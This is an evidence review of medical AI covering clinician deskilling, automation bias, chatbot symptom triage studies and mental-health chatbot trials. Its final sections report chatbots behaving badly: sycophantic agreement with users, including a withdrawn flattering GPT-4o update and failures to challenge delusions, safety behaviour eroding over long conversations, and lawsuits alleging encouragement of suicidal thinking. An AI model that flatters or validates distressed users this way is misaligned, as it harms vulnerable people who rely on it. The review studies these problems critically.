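A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured skill by the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

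| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after they stopped using AI than before they started, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, but it could still affect a hospital that uses AI permanently whenever the software breaks down.

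Two other differences could have hidden a loss of skill in Norway. The study excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which might be the ones a less attentive doctor misses. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could mask some harm from AI. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a temporary drop in performance plausible but do not establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

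### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Experienced doctors learned to work without AI, but trainees who always have it may never learn to. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this risk "never-skilling".

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using AI, but the benefit did not clearly last. Their detection rate was higher afterwards than at the start (36.3% against 31.9%), but most of that rise disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each examination. Using AI apparently had little lasting effect on their skill, good or bad. However, three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. All seven had done at least 100 before the study began, so it provides little evidence about complete beginners.

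Research outside diagnosis suggests that AI's effect on skill depends on what it does for the learner. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports an experiment in robot-assisted surgery in which trainees practised stitching a kidney wound. Those given AI guidance showing how an expert would move did better than the control group, even in tests without the guidance. By contrast, Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% in a quiz on what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The results probably differ because the surgical trainees still had to make every stitch themselves, while the engineers could leave much of the thinking to the assistant. However, the tasks and the people were also very different.

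Some lost skills may not matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The comparison with AI is fair for skills that serve only as a backup and become unnecessary as technology improves, but it is less reassuring about diagnosis, because hospitals count on doctors' own skill to catch the AI's errors.

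### Remedies that researchers have tested

Physicians in the Pakistani trial showed automation bias even though they had been trained in AI. The training may have reduced the bias, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

Explanations of the AI's recommendations have also helped less than hoped. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

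More evidence supports asking clinicians to form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an LLM's explanation.

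Whether clinicians see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own seems to make little difference to their overall accuracy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The two AI groups scored within three percentage points of each other, and both scored higher than clinicians using conventional resources. However, average scores could be similar even if one order led clinicians to accept more bad advice and the other led them to reject more good advice.

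Other trials suggest that such a trade-off exists. In the nephrology trial, doctors who judged first almost never gave up a right answer, but they corrected fewer than half of the mistakes that GPT-5 could have fixed. But the dermatology doctors also judged first, and they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the AI disagreed. Judging first is probably most worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer would be especially dangerous, and for trainees, who need to practise reasoning for themselves.

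Remedies for deskilling are less developed. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, said in Lenharo's article that there is "no established solution" yet. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Hospitals could meanwhile schedule regular sessions without AI and track each doctor's performance in them. This would help reveal a decline, but it is not known whether it would prevent one.

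## Is it safe to ask a chatbot about symptoms?

When a hospital's AI makes a mistake, someone with medical training usually has a chance to catch it before it reaches the patient. A person who types symptoms into a chatbot at home doesn't have that protection. Chatbots still appeal to people because the advice is free and available at any hour, even where doctors are scarce.

OpenAI's figures suggest that people use ChatGPT in this way. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026) reports the company's estimate that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and that seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours. Digital Health Insights reports that more than 580,000 messages a week in the United States come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. It attributes the 40 million figure to ChatGPT Health, a newer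 product, but OpenAI published that figure before the product launched.

Many users are trying to decide whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a proposed test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a KFF poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. That works out to about one in eight US adults, close to the 15% in Pew's survey.

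Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Undertriage is treating a problem as less urgent than it is, such as advising rest for a stroke, and it can be fatal. Overtriage is treating a problem as more urgent than it is, such as sending someone with a cold to hospital, which mostly wastes time and money and causes worry.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how well ordinary people do with a chatbot's help comes from a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care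 to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

Three groups each used one LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of Britain's National Health Service. Each group gave 600 answers. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

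When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group was better at naming conditions. Its odds of success were 76% higher than those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 45% to 113%), which implies a success rate of roughly 45%. None of the chatbots made a statistically significant difference to people's choice of action, which matters more for safety. Participants chose the wrong action 57% of the time, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

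### Where the information was lost

Although the models could identify the right condition, it often did not come up in their conversations with users, and when it did, users often left it out of their final answer.

| | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Named by the model, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Mentioned during the conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

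Some of the first loss came from users who left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out necessary information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Andrew Bean said in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). He added that doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient might not think to mention.

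The models also misread what users wrote. In one conversation, an LLM focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Another recommended both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number. Two users given the brain-bleed scenario sent very similar messages and got opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one of them, who reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. It correctly advised the other user to seek emergency care.

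The second loss was larger. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The way chatbots write may partly explain this. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a dizzy user whose chatbot puts the one question that matters at the end of a long answer, after self-care tips and emergency warnings.

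The participants in the Oxford trial were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully than a participant paid £2.25 to summarise a paragraph, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The trial also used LLMs from 2024, and current ones answer medical questions more accurately.

Improving the models' medical knowledge may not solve the problem, however. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on exam questions while their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with another LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A higher exam score or a successful simulation therefore cannot show that the problem has gone away. The most direct check would be to repeat the trial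 with current models.

### Do newer chatbots ask before they advise?

A chatbot could make up for a user's omissions by asking questions, as a doctor does. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested this in July 2026 with models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each of their four cases began with a vague, misspelled message and revealed the danger later. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply included advice on home care, before the user had answered any questions.

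One case began with a message about throwing up and possible food poisoning. All three models suggested home care and listed warning signs, but none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The imagined patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. A user who stopped reading after the advice on bland food might never have mentioned the insulin.

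Early advice is not always unsafe, and the models did better in other respects. In 8 of the 12 conversations, the first reply also included at least three questions relevant to urgency. When users stated a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep despite the symptoms, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 conversations. All three models also began with emergency warnings when the user first wrote only that the patient's chest hurt. The weakness appeared mainly when the opening message sounded harmless.

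With a short instruction to ask questions first, the models gave no early advice in any of the 12 conversations, so developers could easily fix at least that part of the problem. But the questions were still incomplete. Only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting patient. Hua and colleagues ran each case only once per model, so these counts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

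Google's AMIE, which Brodeur and colleagues tested with real patients in Boston, was designed to avoid this mistake. It questions the patient, summarises the answers and invites corrections before it suggests any diagnosis. This may suit a scheduled chat better than a hurried question late at night, when the user can close the window.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within seven weeks, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had published a test that made headlines because the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

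For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative commented on how serious the symptoms were, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, and ChatGPT Health responded to all 960 by choosing one of four letters.

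On the half of the vignettes that had a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends.

| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health's errors in mild cases were mostly harmless. Most were recommendations to schedule an unnecessary appointment, and none were to go to an emergency department. But in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended care within 24–48 hours instead of emergency care.

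Those 64 responses came from only two medical scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each in two versions. The published figures allow a full breakdown.

| Emergency responses undertriaged | Symptoms only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The asthma patient, a 36-year-old man, had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health identified his slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but then concluded that this did not prove he was in immediate danger, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

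Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health did not undertriage any of them in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%, but both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. Because the test covered only six emergencies, it can reveal a weakness in recognising conditions that are still getting worse, but it cannot estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

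A reviewer made much the same point in the journal's *Peer Review File*. After seeing the textbook cases, the reviewer wrote that the model seemed to perform better in emergencies than first presented. The reviewer also objected that 960 responses were not really 960 tests, because most of the variations hardly affected the answers.

Comments from friends or relatives had an effect only in the vignettes where two adjacent answers were acceptable, where they raised the share of shifted responses from 3.3% to 13.3%. According to the study's abstract, most shifts were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and nearly all the answers given after such comments remained medically acceptable.

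The test results themselves had a much larger effect. ChatGPT Health was right in 77.9% of responses when it had them and 54.6% when it had only symptoms and history. Most people at home have no blood tests to report, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. The study also found that a banner offering help in a suicidal crisis appeared inconsistently.

### The dispute over the four letters

Much of the later argument concerned the prompt, which forced the model to pick a letter and told it not to ask questions. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar objection, telling Gizmodo that the study assessed immediate decisions in a controlled setting, whereas in real use follow-up questions can change the assessment. The company also said that ChatGPT Health was still improving and available only through a waiting list. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI had said the product "isn't intended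 for diagnosis or treatment". But recommending how urgently users should follow up with a clinician is triage, and Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI describing the product as designed to do that.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the prompt affected models' answers. Their first study used newly written scenarios and five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When the models had to choose from lettered options for an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

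An early version of the paper concluded from this that the test format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. The researchers then ran the 60 original Mount Sinai vignettes through six models and got different results. They now say the first study's claim does not hold in general.

| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged (four vignettes) | Correct overall (60 vignettes) |
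|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 21% | 84.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |

This time, free-text answers looked worse than letter answers. One reason is that the Mount Sinai scale has no option for "today". In free text, the models often advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The two LLMs that graded the answers had to convert this advice to a letter, and usually chose C, care within 24–48 hours. Every free-text answer counted as undertriage had advised the patient to get care that day.

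The replication also has limits. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used other models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region. The models generated a new answer for each format, so the study cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how graders scored it. No format let the patient reply, although 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model did not have. The researchers consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment.

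The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot would misdirect a real emergency patient. But the prompt does not explain the asthma result. When given only the symptoms, the six models sent the patient straight to the emergency department in fewer than half of their answers in every format. They did so in none of the 12 answers when the prompt was written in a patient's own style and the models could answer freely.

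Doctors disagree about whether this was a mistake. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases ChatGPT Health undertriaged, but the doctor who audited the replication did not accept that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Being seen "today" may be defensible for a man who can still speak in full sentences. But the letter C meant waiting up to 48 hours, which is harder to defend after four failed doses from a rescue inhaler. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT Health, answering in its own words, would have told him to be seen that day or to wait up to 48 hours.

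The two sides also disagree about how real conversations would change the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their tidy vignettes were an easy test because real users leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask for missing details. The Oxford trial supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' point. Hua and colleagues' conversations suggest that current chatbots do ask questions, but often after giving advice and without asking about the crucial fact.

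### Newer results on breathing problems

Xiao, Liao and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a respiratory study published in November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026, they put 150 questions to three chatbots, using the same websites as the public. They took 100 of the questions from enquiries that patients had posted publicly. The chatbots answered in their own words, and respiratory physicians graded each answer on a five-level scale that included same-day care, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

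| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers (150 questions) | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Overtriage (150 questions) | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Undertriage (50 emergencies) | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Severe undertriage (50 emergencies) | 2% | 6% | 10% |

These rates are imprecise because they are based on only 50 emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is 4 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 19%. The counts for emergencies are also inconsistent. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 42 acceptable recommendations and undertriaged 4 cases. The other 4 answers must have contained no recommendation, because an emergency can't be rated too urgent. Yet the study reports only 2 such answers for ChatGPT-5.5 across all 150 questions. The other two chatbots' figures have the same problem, so the undertriage rates could be somewhat higher than reported.

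When the researchers repeated every question several days later, ChatGPT-5.5 contradicted its earlier advice once, Gemini three times and Grok five times. As in the Mount Sinai test, no one was there to answer a chatbot's questions, so a longer conversation might have corrected some errors.

These results are much better than the 52% headline figure, but the cases are too different to show that chatbots improved between January and July. Performance also varies by subject. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 missed none of 28 emergencies but rated many milder cases as more urgent than they were.

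Even a low error rate matters when 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. If one in 1,000 of them has an emergency, and ChatGPT advises 8% of those people to seek less urgent care than they need, that would be 3,200 people a day. The one in 1,000 is an invented figure, and some of these people would stay at home or go to hospital whatever ChatGPT said. A chatbot's advice to seek urgent care is usually worth following, because a false alarm does little harm. But its reassurance is a weak reason to stay at home with symptoms that are severe or getting worse, especially if it has not asked about other illnesses and medicines.

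### What happens to real patients

Little of this evidence comes from people who were ill when they asked. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies of tools that patients use before contacting a clinic. All four tools followed fixed rules rather than using machine learning. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed research on chatbots and found that studies largely measured what people intended to do, not whether they followed the advice or sought care.

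*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed the largest data set, 116,890 sessions on the public symptom checker Symptomate from January to August 2025. Users could choose an LLM chat or an older questionnaire. The study recorded what care they planned to seek but, again, not whether they sought it or recovered.

One study looked at the care people actually sought. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises this research by Cotte and colleagues, which found that an AI platform for assessing symptoms reduced patients' uncertainty and encouraged more appropriate use of health care. These findings are promising, but they do not establish that anyone's health improved, and results from a dedicated symptom checker may not apply to a general chatbot.

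The Boston study of AMIE involved real patients, but it excluded emergencies, and a doctor corrected any errors with the patient straight after the chat. It therefore provides little evidence about someone alone at home deciding whether to call an ambulance.

A randomised trial of whether it is safe to ask a chatbot about symptoms would compare chatbots with people's usual sources of health advice and count delays in emergency care, hospital admissions and deaths. It would need very many participants because few everyday health questions involve emergencies. Chatbot companies have enough users, but researchers would have to link private conversations to medical records, and many people might refuse.

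## Do chatbots help or harm people in mental distress?

Some people in distress use therapy chatbots, which psychologists designed as a treatment, while others confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the randomised trials have tested therapy chatbots, often with staff ready to step in. The best-known reports of serious harm concern general chatbots, which people usually use with no clinician monitoring the conversation.

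### The Therabot trial

Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States have developed since 2019, was the first generative AI therapy chatbot tested in a randomised trial. Its training dialogues imitated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that go with them. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the researchers gave Therabot to 106 of 210 adults who reported significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, and put the other 104 on a waiting list to receive it eight weeks later. The Therabot group got daily prompts for four weeks, then could use it as they liked for four more.

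After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points among people using Therabot and by 2.63 points among those on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the most quoted result, a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms among people who used the chatbot Therabot. At four weeks, the waiting-list group had improved 43% as much as the Therabot group, so much of the change would probably have happened anyway. The senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, compared the results to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy, but no group in the trial saw a human therapist.

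Staff supervised Therabot throughout the trial. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. At the same rate, a million users would require about 140,000 safety interventions. The trial therefore tested Therabot with a supervising team that would be hard to provide on a large scale. Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The researchers still held that view in July 2026, when Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* repeated their warning that such systems can become dangerous to people in crisis without a clinician's oversight.

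### Why a waiting list flatters a treatment

Comparing an app with a waiting list can make the app look more effective than it is. People on the list know they are not being treated yet, and some may put off changing anything until their turn comes. They may also rate their symptoms more severely than people who have just spent weeks with a new app.

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem in 333 trials of therapy with human support. It reported each result as an effect size, the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Therapy had an average effect of 0.95 against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care. Patients who received therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, so the difference came mainly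 from the comparison groups, which improved by 0.37 on waiting lists and 0.64 in usual care.

If Therabot's advantage shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 2.3 points instead of 3.5. This is a rough estimate, because a chatbot may differ from the therapies in those trials.

A study with no comparison group can exaggerate a treatment's benefit even more. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 US adults who used Slingshot AI's chatbot. Depression fell by an effect size of 0.93 within ten weeks. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved without the chatbot. The researchers also classed 57% of participants as non-responders.

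### A larger and longer trial

A trial in Israel in 2025 compared a chatbot called Kai with a waiting list and with group therapy led by a person. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues) reports on 995 distressed university students who took part for 12 weeks, with a follow-up three months later. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) apparently describes the same trial, though with 977 students. It gives the average symptom scores, where higher means worse.

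| | Anxiety before | Anxiety after 12 weeks | Depression before | Depression after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

More than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety came from the other students becoming more anxious. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* says the trial took place during prolonged security tensions in Israel, which may explain the rise. Because the researchers assigned students at random, Kai may have protected its users from some of that stress.

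The comparison with group therapy is less impressive than it sounds. Kai did better on anxiety, but group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial. Students in group therapy attended about ten of the 12 sessions on average, yet their anxiety rose as much as it did among students on the waiting list. Group therapy did help with depression, but the difference between it and Kai was not significant under the researchers' stricter threshold.

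The participants had mild symptoms on average, and the trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. Only 64% completed the three-month follow-up. Like Therabot, Kai had human backup. Software flagged signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them. The university ran the study in collaboration with the Kai.ai platform, so a repeat by an independent team would be valuable.

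### Does talking to the chatbot add anything?

Some of the benefit may come from the exercises a chatbot delivers, which people could also get from a book. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared an app from the company Limbic with a digital workbook containing the same CBT course, in a study of 540 US adults. Over six weeks, the app's users opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. Several of the researchers work for Limbic and had no obvious reason to understate the app's benefits.

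A therapy chatbot may not be better than a general one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial in which 44 people used a therapy app, 60 talked to ChatGPT (mostly GPT-4o) about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had improved more than the third group on one depression scale (effect sizes 0.47 and 0.44), but a second depression scale showed no significant benefit from either chatbot. The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. It recorded no safety incidents, but a serious problem that affects one ChatGPT user in 100 could easily fail to appear among 60.

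The longest trial found no benefit, though it tested a maternal health chatbot that was not designed as therapy. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new parents either the chatbot or a monthly children's book. After 12 months, depression scores were only 0.23 points lower in the chatbot group (95% confidence interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 higher).

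Reviews that pool the trials suggest a small effect on depression and little or none on anxiety. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an analysis of 20 trials of generative AI. The effect size for depression was 0.21, though zero remained possible under a more cautious calculation. For anxiety, it was 0.14 and not statistically significant. The reviewers judged 14 of the trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

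Two other reviews found larger average effects on depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found an effect of 0.40 for depression and close to zero for anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found 0.46 for depression, but its confidence interval included zero, which contradicts the significant P value printed beside it.

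### How a general chatbot might do harm

Therapists sometimes have to disagree with patients, but chatbots tend to agree with their users. This tendency, called sycophancy, arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people often prefer replies that support them. If a depressed person writes that their friends would be happier without them, an agreeable reply can strengthen the belief that cognitive behavioural therapy would teach them to question. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering, and later said that the update had also validated doubts and fuelled anger. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The study concerned everyday conflicts, so it doesn't show how sycophancy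 affects patients.

Safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation. Each reply depends on everything written so far, and hundreds of messages in one tone may outweigh the model's safety training. The main evidence is OpenAI's admission, in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a crisis line at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules.

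Emotional dependence is harder to study, because lonely people may use chatbots more to begin with. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 adults for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But the participants chose how much to use it, so this part of the study could not separate cause from effect. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students wrote about twice as much to the chatbot as the least lonely, and lonelier students' anxiety fell more. Heavy use is therefore not proof of harm, though someone whose anxiety falls may still be seeing less of their friends.

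People with delusions may be at particular risk from a chatbot that accepts a false belief and helps them elaborate it. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, gave models messages from imagined patients, including one who believed they were already dead. The models often failed to challenge such beliefs. Psychiatrists have also described patients whose delusions grew during long chats. But the onset of psychosis can itself lead someone to sleep little, withdraw from others and talk to a chatbot for hours, so the timing alone cannot show whether the chats contributed to the illness or resulted from it.

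### Crisis figures and lawsuits

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some probably counted more than once.

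These figures show how many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not whether doing so helps or harms them. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the counts depend heavily on how it defines and finds them.

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a death. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

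Lawsuits and case reports cannot show how often harm occurs or prove that a chatbot caused it. A transcript may show that a chatbot wrote something dangerous, but not what the person would have done otherwise. No one knows how many similar deaths go unreported, or how many people chatbots have persuaded to seek help. An August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of LLM chatbots, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), listed 22 types of harm but concluded that the frequency and impact of problems such as sycophancy remain unclear.

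### The missing crisis banner

Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, who tested ChatGPT Health on physical emergencies, also checked its response to suicidal thoughts. The product can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the US crisis line. The researchers ran 14 vignettes, each in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only 4 of the vignettes, and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10.

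One vignette described a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only the patient's account, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to the danger.

The banner also appeared less often when the patient had named a method, which usually signals greater risk. It was shown in one of the six vignettes with a method and, by subtraction, in three of the other eight. These numbers are too small to establish a general pattern, but the blood test example shows that the safeguard was erratic. In both versions of that case, with or without the banner, ChatGPT Health still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the researchers considered acceptable.

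### What developers have changed

Before that test, OpenAI had said in its October 2025 post that an update to GPT-5, made with help from more than 170 clinicians, reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new version's responses met the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. It had introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

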